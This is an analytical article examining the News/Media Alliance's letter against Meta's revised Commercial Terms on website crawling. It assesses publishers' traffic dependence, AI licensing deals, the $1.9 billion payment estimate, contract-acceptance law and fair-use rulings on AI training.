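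Some opponents of the federal bill worry about its effect on journalism. Brown cites the copyright coalition Re:Create, which argues that reporters sometimes need automated tools that do not reveal an investigation to its subject. For instance, a reporter checking whether a shop charges different customers different prices may get misleading results if the shop can recognise the requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposes the bill. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, accept that badly configured or malicious bots can slow down websites or take them offline, but object to "unmasking all bots" as the remedy.

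Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version on 18 November, with the support of 131 organisations, according to the Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then. The House text would not take effect until 180 days after becoming law.

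## The letter's case on payment and market power

The Alliance argues in the letter that publishers cannot do without Meta's platforms, and that the new terms make access to their websites a condition of staying. It says Meta could use what it collects in products that compete with publishers for readers and advertisers. Because Meta would have the articles free, the market for paid licences would shrink. Publishers would then produce less reporting, and the harm would "fall hardest" on local and independent ones. The Alliance adds an estimate that Meta already owes US publishers nearly $2 billion a year.

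Coffey concludes from this that Meta's conduct is "an exercise of market power and is anticompetitive". The letter's only evidence of market power is a reference to the "scale and reach" of Meta's platforms, and Rijo points out that the letter mentions no complaint to an antitrust authority. An open letter does not have to prove a legal case, but some of the claims in this argument have much better support than others.

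### How much publishers depend on Facebook and Instagram

Chartbeat, which measures website audiences, collects traffic data from 565 US and UK news sites. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Publisher traffic sources* that social media supplied 12.99 percent of these sites' traffic in July 2025 and search 19.03 percent. Facebook sent them 474.6 million visits that month, Instagram 14.9 million, X 31.8 million and Reddit 19.1 million. Meta's two platforms accounted for about nine tenths of the visits from these four, which puts Meta's share of all traffic at a little under 12 percent.

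That share looks small partly because 39 percent of the traffic was internal, from readers moving between pages of the same site. Excluding internal traffic, about a fifth of visits came from Meta. A publisher that left Facebook and Instagram would lose that fifth, and few businesses would give up so many incoming customers over a contract clause.

Publishers used to depend on Facebook much more. Visits from Facebook to the Chartbeat sites peaked at 1.5 billion in March 2020 and fell to 368.6 million in December 2024, after Meta gave users' posts priority over publishers' pages. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared news posts with posts from 21 non-news pages, including Walmart's and Netflix's, and concluded that Facebook's ranking had made news less visible. Traffic recovered somewhat in 2025, when Meta began showing people more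 political content again. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported that Facebook referrals in November 2025 were 23 percent higher than a year earlier in the United States, but still 43 percent below their May 2023 level worldwide.

Publishers lost most of their Facebook traffic and many are still in business, which weakens the claim that they cannot leave. But Meta caused much of that loss, and part of the recovery, by changing its ranking system. Because Meta can do this without negotiating, it has considerable power over publishers, even if it sends them fewer readers than it once did.

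The available revenue figure is older and comes from Meta. *New Analysis Shows News Industry Reaps Considerable Economic Benefit from Facebook* (2023) puts the benefit of Facebook at about 1 to 1.5 percent of publishers' revenue. The figure comes from a report Meta commissioned from NERA Economic Consulting. Its author, Jeffrey Eisenach, found "no economic foundation" for calling Facebook a "must have" platform for publishers. Newspapers also earn money from print and from existing subscribers, so Facebook's share of their revenue could plausibly be well below its share of their traffic. Still, a worldwide average is a poor guide to an online-only local site that finds most of its new subscribers on Facebook. The Alliance could have asked its more than 2,000 members, but Coffey gives no figure for their traffic or revenue.

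Falling search traffic may have made Facebook more important to small publishers, which lost the most search traffic according to the Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). But other sources have filled part of the gap. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) shows that visits from emails, apps and private messages, which Chartbeat calls "dark social", rose from about 7 percent of traffic in 2024 to 10 percent in January 2026.

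Competition among publishers makes leaving Facebook harder than the averages suggest. If one local newspaper closes its Page, its readers on Facebook will see a rival's articles instead. Each publisher may therefore stay even if they would all prefer to leave together.

### Website access as a condition of staying

The claim that Meta made staying conditional is the easiest to verify, because the contract would have required a business that rejected the crawling clause to stop using Meta's products for business. Meta's replies about overlapping contracts and unchanged crawling did not give publishers a way to refuse the licence and keep their accounts. *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026) reported Meta's assurance that advertisers would keep their controls over generative AI features in its Ads Manager, but that did not give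 publishers a way to do so either.

Such a condition resembles what economists call tying, in which a seller with power over one product makes customers accept another to get it, except that Meta would have made customers hand something over. Most conditions that companies attach to their services do not harm competition, because customers can go elsewhere. To show that this one was anticompetitive, the Alliance would need to define the market in which Meta is powerful and show that publishers have no adequate substitute for Meta. It would also need to show harm to competition, beyond its members' lost income, and answer Meta's explanation that it wanted accurate product information.

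Coffey could have cited more than Meta's size. *Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023), the source of the $1.9 billion estimate, notes that several governments and independent analysts have found that large platforms have significant market power over news publishers. It also cites figures that put Facebook's share of US display advertising revenue in 2023 at close to 35 percent. But that share mainly measures Meta's position with advertisers. The letter's case depends on Meta's position with publishers seeking readers, and the traffic figures are better evidence of that. They show that Meta supplies many readers and that losing them would hurt publishers, but they don't prove that publishers have no alternative. Regulators and courts in several countries were already examining the terms by early November.

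### Products that could compete with publishers

Meta already offers products that answer questions about the news. Meta (2025) promised that real-time news answers in its Meta AI assistant would draw on partners' articles and link to them. By July 2026 its partners included CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, USA Today and News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta has since launched Muse, a personal assistant that reportedly reached 10 million US downloads in 40 days. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Muse arrived in Britain in late November and that each new country brings users who ask about local news, sport and politics.

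Publishers' experience with Google gives them reason to doubt Meta's answer that the links bring them new readers. People Inc., which owns *People* and Allrecipes, had 26 percent fewer visits to its main websites as Google spread its AI-written summaries, and its digital advertising revenue fell 8 percent, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026). But USA Today Co., which owns many local newspapers, told investors in the spring that the summaries had only a small effect on its digital advertising (Digiday's *Media Briefing*, 2026). Meta's assistants could also take fewer readers from publishers than Google's summaries do, because the summaries appear where readers used to find links to articles, while people who ask Muse a question might never have searched for an article.

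After Meta limited the clause to "advertising and business products" in mid-October, it had a weaker claim to use crawled articles in a consumer assistant. The change did not affect the Alliance's point about advertisers, because Meta and newspapers sell advertising to the same businesses. If Meta used a local newspaper's reporting to learn what readers care about, it could offer the town's shops better-targeted advertisements and take their business from the newspaper.

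### What AI companies pay for news

AI companies license news both for training and for retrieval, in which a finished product looks up current articles to answer a user's question. News Corp's contract with Meta covers both, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026). The contract lets Meta retrieve new articles from News Corp's American and British titles and train on older ones.

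Publishers and AI companies rarely disclose prices, so most of the amounts below come from press reports.

| AI company | Publisher | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | News Corp, March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Meta | People Inc., December 2025 | Multi-year "all-you-can-eat flat access"; price not disclosed |
| Meta | Condé Nast, reported November 2026 | Multi-year; price not disclosed |
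| OpenAI | News Corp, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Amazon | *The New York Times*, 2025 | About $20 million to $25 million a year |
| ProRata and Bria | Alliance members that opt in | Half of revenue, divided according to use |

The OpenAI figure appears in The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. According to these reports, News Corp could receive about $100 million a year from two AI companies.

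In 2019 Meta agreed to three-year deals worth roughly $105 million in total for American news in Facebook's news tab, and in 2022 it began telling publishers it would not renew them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). The deals came to about $35 million a year across all the publishers, less than Meta may now pay News Corp alone.

Publishers are already reporting revenue from the new deals. People Inc.'s revenue from "licensing and other" rose 49 percent from a year earlier to $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, and the company named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. The income can be irregular. At USA Today Co., revenue in the category that includes AI licensing fell from $33.75 million in the first quarter, when it was helped by agreements with Meta and Microsoft, to $20.4 million in the second, PPC Land reported. Analysts quoted by Digiday were not yet convinced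 that such income would make up for the advertising revenue that publishers lose as their traffic falls.

The letter calls this a "robust licensing market". That description is reasonable for the largest publishers. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley considers the market for training licences "largely limited" to famous news sources and companies that can assemble large collections, according to a summary of The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026). Coffey was also more cautious in an interview with Digiday, speaking of "a chance for a healthy marketplace" while courts decide whether AI companies have to pay.

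### The Alliance's licensing programme

The Alliance has tried to bring smaller publishers into this market. Its AI licensing programme lets members license their text to two AI companies, ProRata and Bria. ProRata runs an answer engine called Gist.AI. Bria supplies a system that other businesses can sell under their own names and that uses licensed articles to answer their customers' questions. Each company promises publishers 50 percent of the relevant revenue and divides that share among them using software that estimates how much each publisher's content contributed to the answers.

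Participation is voluntary, and each publisher signs its own contract with the AI company. The Alliance negotiates the standard text, which members cannot alter and generally may not disclose. This arrangement suits a local newspaper that could not get a meeting with OpenAI, but half of a start-up's revenue may be very little money. The Alliance has published the percentage but not the amounts its members receive.

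Only members can join the programme, so a healthy market for licences also makes Alliance membership more valuable. This stake is a reason to check the Alliance's claims about the market, but it doesn't make them wrong, since members that have signed these licences would also lose if the market shrank.

### How the clause could lower licence fees

Meta has continued to sign paid deals. Roger Lynch, then chief executive of Condé Nast, told staff about the publisher's agreement with Meta before leaving in early November, and Davies reported it on 30 November. These deals do not show what Meta would have paid with the crawling clause in force, because the clause never took effect. This weakens the obvious reply to the Alliance, that a company planning to take news for free would not be buying it.

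The clause could have lowered prices without ending licensing. Holder and colleagues use the economist John Nash's bargaining model, in which two parties compare a deal with what each would have without one. In a simple case, the two parties split the gain from the deal equally. If a publisher's articles are worth $10 million a year to Meta, and Meta gets nothing without a licence, the gain is $10 million a year and the publisher receives $5 million of it.

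Now suppose the clause lets Meta obtain $6 million of that value for free. A licence adds only the remaining $4 million, perhaps because it includes subscriber-only articles or permits uses that the clause does not cover. An equal split of the gain now gives the publisher $2 million, so Meta still signs a licence but pays 60 percent less for it.

The size of this effect depends on how much the clause let Meta do. Under the revised wording, Meta would have had little claim to use crawled articles in Meta AI or Muse, the main use the recent licences cover, so the effect on the price of those licences might have been small. It could have been large under the original wording. The Alliance also complained that Meta had not confirmed that the new terms would leave existing contracts in place, and a publisher with a paid licence would want that confirmation in writing.

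Although the clause would not have given OpenAI or Amazon any rights, it might have reduced what they paid for licences, because a company is less willing to pay for something that its competitor gets free.

### Less reporting, especially locally

The Alliance predicts "fewer reporters covering fewer communities" but presents no data. Losing the prospect of payments from technology companies could plausibly lead publishers to hire fewer reporters. After Australia passed a law in 2021 to make Google and Facebook negotiate payments, publishers there received about US$150 million a year, and *The Guardian*'s Australian division added 50 journalists, according to Holder and colleagues.

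But American newspapers began to decline long before the crawling clause. Meta notes that daily circulation was already falling before most people had the internet, and that classified advertising peaked in 2000. By 2023 about 200 US counties had no newspaper, and more than 1,500 had only one. Nobody could easily separate the effect of one contract from everything else that had reduced newspapers' income.

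Whether local publishers would suffer most depends on the kind of loss. The clause would have taken little existing licensing income from them, because few have AI deals of any size. They stood to lose future income, which could be significant. Mike Reed, the chief executive of USA Today Co., expects AI companies to value real-time content more than archives. A small newspaper may be the only source of new reporting on its town council, and an AI assistant needs that reporting to answer questions about the town. But the newspaper is in a weak position to negotiate, because Meta can do without coverage of any one town.

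### How the $1.9 billion estimate works

The letter says that, "by one estimate", Meta already owes US publishers nearly $2 billion a year for their journalism. The estimate comes from a paper by four researchers. Two of them, Patrick Holder and Haris Tabakovic, work at the consulting firm The Brattle Group, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, partly funded their research. The other two, Haaris Mateen of the University of Houston and Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University, received no funding for it.

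Holder and colleagues estimated Facebook's US advertising revenue, worked out the part that came from news, and gave publishers half:

```
$53 billion × 59% × 94% × 13.2% ≈ $3.9 billion
$3.9 billion × 50% ≈ $1.9 billion
```

The $53 billion is Meta's advertising revenue in 2022 from users in the United States and Canada, about 94 percent of which came from the United States. Facebook brought in about 59 percent of Meta's advertising revenue, and Instagram brought in most of the rest. The paper gives the intermediate result as $3.8 billion in the text and $4.5 billion in a footnote. The $4.5 billion is a mistake, since the footnote's own inputs multiply to $3.9 billion, but it does not affect the final figure.

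The 13.2 percent figure is the share of Facebook time that users spend on news, and it is the least certain input. The researchers calculated it from a survey by the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues, published in 2020. For each respondent, they multiplied the total time spent on news by the share that came through Facebook, then divided the result by the time spent on Facebook. Someone who followed the news for 40 minutes a day, got a fifth of it from Facebook and spent an hour there would spend 8 of those 60 minutes on news, or about 13 percent. People often misjudge how long they spend on these activities, and the survey came before the fall in news visibility between 2021 and 2024.

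Other measures give quite different shares. Holder and colleagues mention a Canadian study in which news accounted for 5.3 percent of interactions on Facebook. They calculated a share of 20 percent themselves, using Facebook's figure for the average time people spend on the platform. Meta says links to news make up less than 3 percent of what people see in their feeds. The table applies each share to the same $29.4 billion of US revenue and varies the publishers' portion.

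| Share of Facebook attributed to news | Publishers get 50% | Publishers get 40% | Publishers get 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (Meta's upper figure for news links) | $0.44 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.26 billion |
| 5.3% (Canadian interactions) | $0.78 billion | $0.62 billion | $0.47 billion |
| 13.2% (the paper's main estimate) | $1.94 billion | $1.55 billion | $1.16 billion |
| 20% (Facebook's figure for time spent) | $2.94 billion | $2.35 billion | $1.76 billion |

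The result therefore ranges from about a quarter of a billion dollars to nearly three billion. Holder and colleagues call their figure of $1.9 billion conservative, and argue that publishers would still be underpaid even if the assumptions changed a lot. Most of the table supports that argument, because Meta's earlier American deals came to about $35 million a year, but the precise figure has much less support.

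The equal split comes partly from bargaining theory and partly from older contracts. The researchers searched a database of licences, found 48 that involved news content, and kept the six they judged comparable, all signed between 1997 and 2007. Publishers received 40 to 50 percent of revenue in these contracts, averaging about 46 percent. In 1997, for instance, the *Los Angeles Times* licensed its news to a service for pagers and mobile phones for 40 percent of gross revenue. But these distributors received the news itself, so the contracts look more like today's AI licences than like Facebook's feed, where a publisher usually posts a headline and a link to its own site.

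### Objections to the estimate

Meta has no legal duty to pay this sum, although "owes" suggests a debt. Holder and colleagues estimated what a fair payment would be if Congress passed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a 2023 bill to let publishers bargain collectively. The bill did not become law. It remained central to their argument when two of them answered questions and criticism in Poynter (2024).

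The sum also doesn't subtract what publishers already gain from the platforms, including readers. Holder and colleagues accept that any payment should be net of those gains, but they had no reliable US data on them. Mi3 reports that Meta valued the traffic it sent to Australian publishers at AU$115 million. A similar deduction in the United States could be large.

A more serious objection is that the calculation treats 13.2 percent of users' time as 13.2 percent of revenue, when Facebook might keep much of that revenue without news. If Facebook removed news and people spent three quarters of that time on other posts with the same advertisements, it would lose about $1 billion a year, and half of that would be roughly $500 million. Meta says something close to this happens. It describes news as "highly substitutable", and according to Mumbrella's *‘News is not the reason people use Facebook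 and Instagram’*, it reported that Facebook gained active users in Canada after it removed news there in 2023.

Holder and colleagues take the opposite view, that news is a "must-have" which brings people back to Facebook and builds a habit, so Facebook could lose more than the time users spend on news. The Canadian result is evidence against this view, but it is not decisive because it comes from Meta and covers the number of users, not the time they spend or the revenue they bring. Facebook might also have grown faster with news. The researchers would prefer to compare similar groups of users with and without news, but they had no access to the necessary data.

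Matching Australia's actual payments per person would cost Google and Facebook together roughly $2 billion a year in the US, which has about thirteen times Australia's population. The paper's estimate for the two companies is $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion. Holder and colleagues would reply that negotiated payments are too low because the platforms have market power. That may be true, but it makes the estimate hard to check against any actual deal.

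### Meta's view of what news is worth

Meta has long argued that it gains little from news. The NERA report, quoted in Tobitt's *Facebook report disparages news* (2023), put Meta's willingness to pay for news at "in most cases, zero". The same report gave the figure of less than 3 percent, which Owen (2023) found was based on Meta's internal global data for 90 days in 2022. The figure counts only posts with links to articles. Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, called it "a preposterous figure" and pointed to all the discussion of news on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *News Corp. CEO Blasts Meta's Claim*. Thomson was selling news to technology companies, but his objection is sound, because a long argument under a post about an election keeps people on Facebook whether or not the post has a link.

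Meta's argument is also hard to reconcile with its claim to have market value for publishers. If Facebook loses nothing when news disappears, while publishers lose a fifth of their incoming visits, Meta has the stronger negotiating position. As news matters less to Meta, the fair payment shrinks, but Meta can impose terms more easily.

In 2023 Meta defended its refusal to pay by saying that publishers chose to post their links, and that Facebook "does not actively scrape" for news to put in people's feeds. That defence would not apply to the crawling clause, under which Meta could have collected articles that publishers had never posted.

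Meta does place some value on news, since it has agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. This is compatible with the NERA report, which valued links in Facebook's feed, because the new contract covers whole articles for AI products. Holder and colleagues' $1.9 billion estimate is also limited to the feed, as a share of Facebook's advertising revenue from news there before accounting for AI. Recent AI licences are a closer guide to the price of the articles that Meta would have crawled.

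## What the letter demanded and whether publishers could refuse consent

The letter calls on Meta to withdraw the new terms, respond publicly and hold talks about any future ones. Coffey cites an estimate that Meta owes US publishers nearly $2 billion a year, but does not ask Meta to pay it. The letter closes with a notice that the Alliance's members do not consent to the terms. That notice would probably have done little to protect a publisher that kept using its business account after the terms took effect.

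### The demands

The News/Media Alliance demanded that Meta withdraw the revised Commercial Terms before 30 October, when they were due to take effect, and respond publicly by 26 October. It sent the letter on a Thursday, so Meta had two working days and a weekend to answer.

The Alliance asked for less in its press release of the same day, *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta Demanding It Withdraw New Harmful Terms* (2026). As Rijo noticed, it asked Meta only to withdraw "the crawling provision". Meta could have met that request by deleting one paragraph, while keeping the indemnity in Section 6a, which Coffey attacks in a footnote, and the broad permission to use what businesses post on its services.

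The letter lists four matters for the talks:

- which Meta products would use the scraped content, and for what purposes
- how publishers could opt in to scraping separately from getting access to Meta's business products
- which crawlers, fetchers and other bots Meta would use
- how Meta would ensure that it respected robots.txt files, registration walls and paywalls

The separate opt-in would have changed the most. It would have let a local newspaper keep its Facebook Page and still refuse the crawling. The list does not include payment, but publishers that were free to refuse could have asked for a fee. The other three items concern how Meta would treat publishers that had agreed.

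Coffey did not ask how long Meta could keep the articles, whether a publisher could later have them deleted, or how anyone would check that Meta kept its word. These omissions are surprising because the letter warns that the harm will be "practically impossible to undo" once Meta has built the content into its products.

In the letter, Coffey also asks Meta to write its assurances into the contract, arguing that it should be willing to do so if the crawling terms "only applied to our ads and business products" and were "not about scraping news sites". Meta could reply that "news site" is hard to define, since many shops publish articles and many newspapers run shops. But a clause limited to product listings would have avoided that problem. Meta later agreed to consult publishers, though on its own timetable.

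### The notice of non-consent

According to the letter, if Meta adopts the terms over members' objections, the members "do not consent to them and reserve all of their legal rights". Coffey adds that Meta may not use their content "for any purpose" unless they have expressly authorised the use in writing.

That is more than US law requires. The Copyright Act requires a signed document for an exclusive licence, but the crawling clause would have created a non-exclusive one, which can arise from a conversation or from conduct. In *Effects Associates v. Cohen* (1990), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that a film-maker had such a licence to use special-effects footage it had commissioned without any written agreement on copyright.

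The phrase "for any purpose" also conflicts with contracts that members have already accepted. Publishers with business accounts have licensed what they post there to Meta, and those that buy advertisements through the self-serve system have accepted the August 2025 crawling permission. Meta could call these agreements written authorisation, because a federal law from 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because it is electronic.

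The notice is more useful where no contract covers the crawling. A company that copies web pages sometimes argues that the owner's silence implied permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada accepted this argument against a writer who knew how to stop Google from storing his pages and chose not to. A New York court rejected a similar argument in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a case about a service that crawled news sites and sent excerpts to its customers. Meta could hardly argue that publishers permitted copying by staying silent after it received the letter.

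### Terms accepted by continued use

A company cannot change a contract without the other side's agreement. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the telephone company Talk America had posted new terms on its website without telling its customer Joe Douglas, who kept using the service. The Ninth Circuit held that Douglas could not accept terms he did not know about.

When customers receive notice, their continued use can count as agreement. In a 2016 case about Facebook's face recognition, a federal judge in California found that users had accepted changed terms because the company had notified them by email and on the site, and they had kept using the site. Companies must be able to show that the notice arrived. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon claimed to have emailed new terms to its delivery drivers but could not produce the email or show that the drivers had received it.

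Meta announced its changes in Meta Business Suite. A small newspaper that posts to Facebook from a phone might never have opened that dashboard, and could have argued that it had no notice. The Alliance's campaign made this argument harder for its members, because a publisher that used the letter to show it had objected would also have shown that it knew about the terms.

California law would probably govern a dispute, since Meta is based there and chooses it in its US contracts. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the state's Supreme Court sided with an employer that had ended a job-security policy of indefinite length. It held that the employer could do so after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, and that employees who stayed had accepted the new policy.

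*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) is more helpful to publishers. The bank's contract allowed it to change the terms of customers' accounts, and it used that power to add an arbitration clause through leaflets sent with their bills. A California appeals court held that the power did not extend to subjects the original contract had not covered. Publishers could argue the same about crawling, which is absent from the 2024 Commercial Terms. But the bank's clause took away the right to a jury trial, which courts guard closely, and Meta could respond that the 2024 terms already covered content licences.

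### Objecting while keeping the account

A publisher that objected to Meta by letter but kept posting would have had to contend with *Diaz v. Sohnen Enterprises* (2019). Erika Diaz's employer told staff that continuing to work there would mean accepting a new arbitration agreement. Diaz refused to sign, and her lawyer wrote to the company that she rejected the agreement but would stay in her job. A California appeals court held, 2–1, that she had accepted it by staying.

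Meta's terms are closely similar, because Section 7 also made continued use count as acceptance. A publisher might reply that Meta could have closed the publisher's account after receiving the objection, and that by keeping it open Meta agreed to continue on the old terms. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Scott v. Education Management* (2016), a non-precedential decision under Pennsylvania law. It refused to treat employees as having accepted an arbitration policy when they had promptly objected and kept working. *Diaz* makes the argument difficult in California.

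The federal appeals court in New York also applied the general rule in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a case about automated data collection. Verio kept querying Register.com's database of internet domain owners although it knew the conditions attached to the data. The court held that Verio accepted those conditions by taking the data with that knowledge, and compared it to a visitor who takes apples from a roadside stand after seeing the price. Publishers could use the same rule against Meta. If a newspaper's website terms forbid AI crawling and Meta knows it, Meta arguably accepts that condition each time it collects an article. The crawling clause would have given Meta a competing contract to rely on.

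Even publishers that had accepted the terms would have had other defences. Under *Graham v. Scissor-Tail* (1981), California courts do not enforce a provision in a standard contract if it falls outside the weaker party's reasonable expectations. Few newspapers that opened a Facebook Page would have expected to license their whole website in return, although weeks of publicity would make it harder for them to claim that they didn't expect it. California courts can also refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable if the contract was reached unfairly and the result is unfairly one-sided. Meta's terms were take-it-or-leave-it, and the licence had little to do with the service most publishers received. However, courts are less protective of businesses than of consumers.

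The letter says publishers would be acting "under duress". In California, economic duress requires a wrongful act that leaves a reasonable person with no practical alternative. Attaching a condition to a free service is not ordinarily wrongful, and the traffic figures suggest that most publishers could have left Meta, though leaving would have hurt them.

The safest way to refuse was therefore to stop using the business account before the terms took effect. Publishers that stayed would have done better to object in their own names and block the crawlers on their servers than to rely on the letter. If they wanted a court to decide the dispute, they would also have needed to opt out of Meta's arbitration clause. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent for other publishers.

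### Whether the Alliance could object for its members

Coffey signed the letter for an association, but each publisher has its own account and contract with Meta. Under US agency law, one party can accept or reject a contract for another only if the other party authorizes it beforehand or approves it afterward. Joining a trade association does not normally give the association that authority. The letter contains no statement that members granted it, and no member list accompanies the notice to identify the accounts it covers.

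A member could have solved this problem by telling Meta that the letter was sent on its behalf. The member would then have been in the same position as any other publisher that objected but kept posting.

The Alliance might have been able to sue on its members' behalf. In *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an association to sue when its members could have sued themselves, the matter is relevant to its purpose, and the case does not require each member to take part. A request to block the terms for every member could meet this test. A copyright claim would not work, because the federal appeals court in New York held in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) that only the owner of a copyright can sue over it, which rules out suits by associations over their members' copyrights.

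Antitrust law also limits collective refusal. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. If the Alliance had organised its members to leave Facebook until Meta paid them, it would have run a similar risk. Stating that its members do not consent is much safer but puts less pressure on Meta.

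### AI training and fair use

The letter ends with its broadest legal claim, that any access or use of members' content "for AI purposes" without express written permission is "contrary to applicable law". US courts have not adopted that rule, and one of the rulings against it was in Meta's favour.

Courts consider four factors in deciding whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on its market. The first factor includes whether the use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character.

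Three weeks before the letter, publishers gained an important precedent in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross, a start-up, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, framing their questions with thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Writing for the Third Circuit, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for a highly similar purpose. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

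A news article should qualify for copyright more easily than a headnote, which often follows the judge's own words. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that, in considering headnotes, the court misapplied the rule against protecting an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) considers the decision a warning to companies such as Meta.

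But Ross's system only returned passages from existing judgments. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasised that the case did not concern generative AI, though copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. The Third Circuit has also not treated all unlicensed commercial copying as unlawful. In April 2026 it found that UpCodes, which had copied technical standards used in the law, would probably succeed with a fair use defence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*.

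In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Meta in a case brought by thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. He found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it, according to *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Chhabria limited the decision to those authors and their arguments. He also suggested that a model able to give accurate information about current events could greatly harm the market for print news, so a newspaper with good evidence of lost readers might win a similar case.

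The judges also disagreed about licence fees, which matter greatly to the Alliance's case. In *Memorandum Opinion*, the trial court's decision against Ross, Bibas (2025) counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Chhabria rejected that kind of harm as circular because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so counting the fee would decide the question in advance.

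In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing the differing rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The magazine publisher Entrepreneur Media has also sued Meta, and its case is due for trial on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

Decisions on news are also pending. In October, the two sides in the New York litigation against OpenAI, whose plaintiffs include news publishers, were contesting motions for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs a week after Coffey's letter. It argues that training does not serve a transformative purpose and that courts must decide fair use case by case, and it accuses the defendants of looking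 for "categorical holdings where there are none". The same objection applies to the News/Media Alliance's claim that all unlicensed AI use is illegal.

"AI purposes" also covers more than training. An assistant that retrieves a current article and repeats much of it competes with the newspaper more directly than a model that was trained on the article years earlier. The *Meltwater* court rejected fair use for a service that supplied news excerpts, which gives publishers a better argument against this kind of product. But copyright does not protect facts, so an assistant that reports the result of a council vote in its own words may use the newspaper's work without copying its expression.

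### Why a licence would still matter to Meta

Heer suspected that the clause would protect Meta if it lost on fair use. The clause would also have been useful if Meta won, because a licence can settle questions that fair use leaves open.

| How courts rule on training with news | Meta's position without the clause | What the clause would add |
|---|---|---|
| Usually fair use | Meta may train on articles, but publishers can dispute how it obtained them | Permission to visit the sites, create accounts and collect the articles |
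| Usually not fair use | Meta needs licences or risks damages | A defence for the uses that the clause permits |
| Different results for different publishers | Meta has to defend each case on its own evidence | The same contractual defence against every publisher that accepted |

A company can pay heavily for how it obtained its copies even when training on them is lawful. In June 2025 another San Francisco judge, William Alsup, ruled that the AI company Anthropic made fair use of books by training its models on them, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement described in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, which came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Crawling a public website is different from downloading pirated books, but the publisher's consent would have helped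 Meta defend its copying of any articles it collected with test credentials.

The clause might also have affected how courts assessed market harm. Courts generally count lost licence fees only in markets that already exist or are likely to develop, a test from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). If thousands of publishers had licensed their websites for free, Meta could have argued that publishers had few fees to lose. The publishers would have answered that Meta obtained those licences by threatening to cut them off, and that Meta's paid deals are better evidence of the market.

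The revised wording limited the licence to advertising and business products, but publishers have difficulty finding out what Meta has copied. Meta said it had trained its AI on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, an idea a California judge called "rather fanciful" in September 2026, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A publisher that had accepted the clause could rarely have shown that Meta had gone beyond it unless Meta disclosed how it used each article.

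### Whether asking for permission concedes that it is needed

Maria Pallante argued that by asking for permission, Meta conceded that it needed it. She also accused Meta of abusing its market power to compel consent. Both claims appear in *Publishers Demand That Meta Drop Onerous New Terms of Service* (2026), a statement by the Association of American Publishers (AAP), which represents book, journal and education publishers.

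The Supreme Court has rejected a similar inference. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked the publisher of "Oh, Pretty Woman" for permission to parody the song, was refused, and released the parody anyway. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the court said that the request might have been a good-faith effort to avoid litigation and did not weigh against fair use. Google also negotiated for a licence to the Java programming platform before copying part of its code without one, and won its fair use case against Oracle in 2021.

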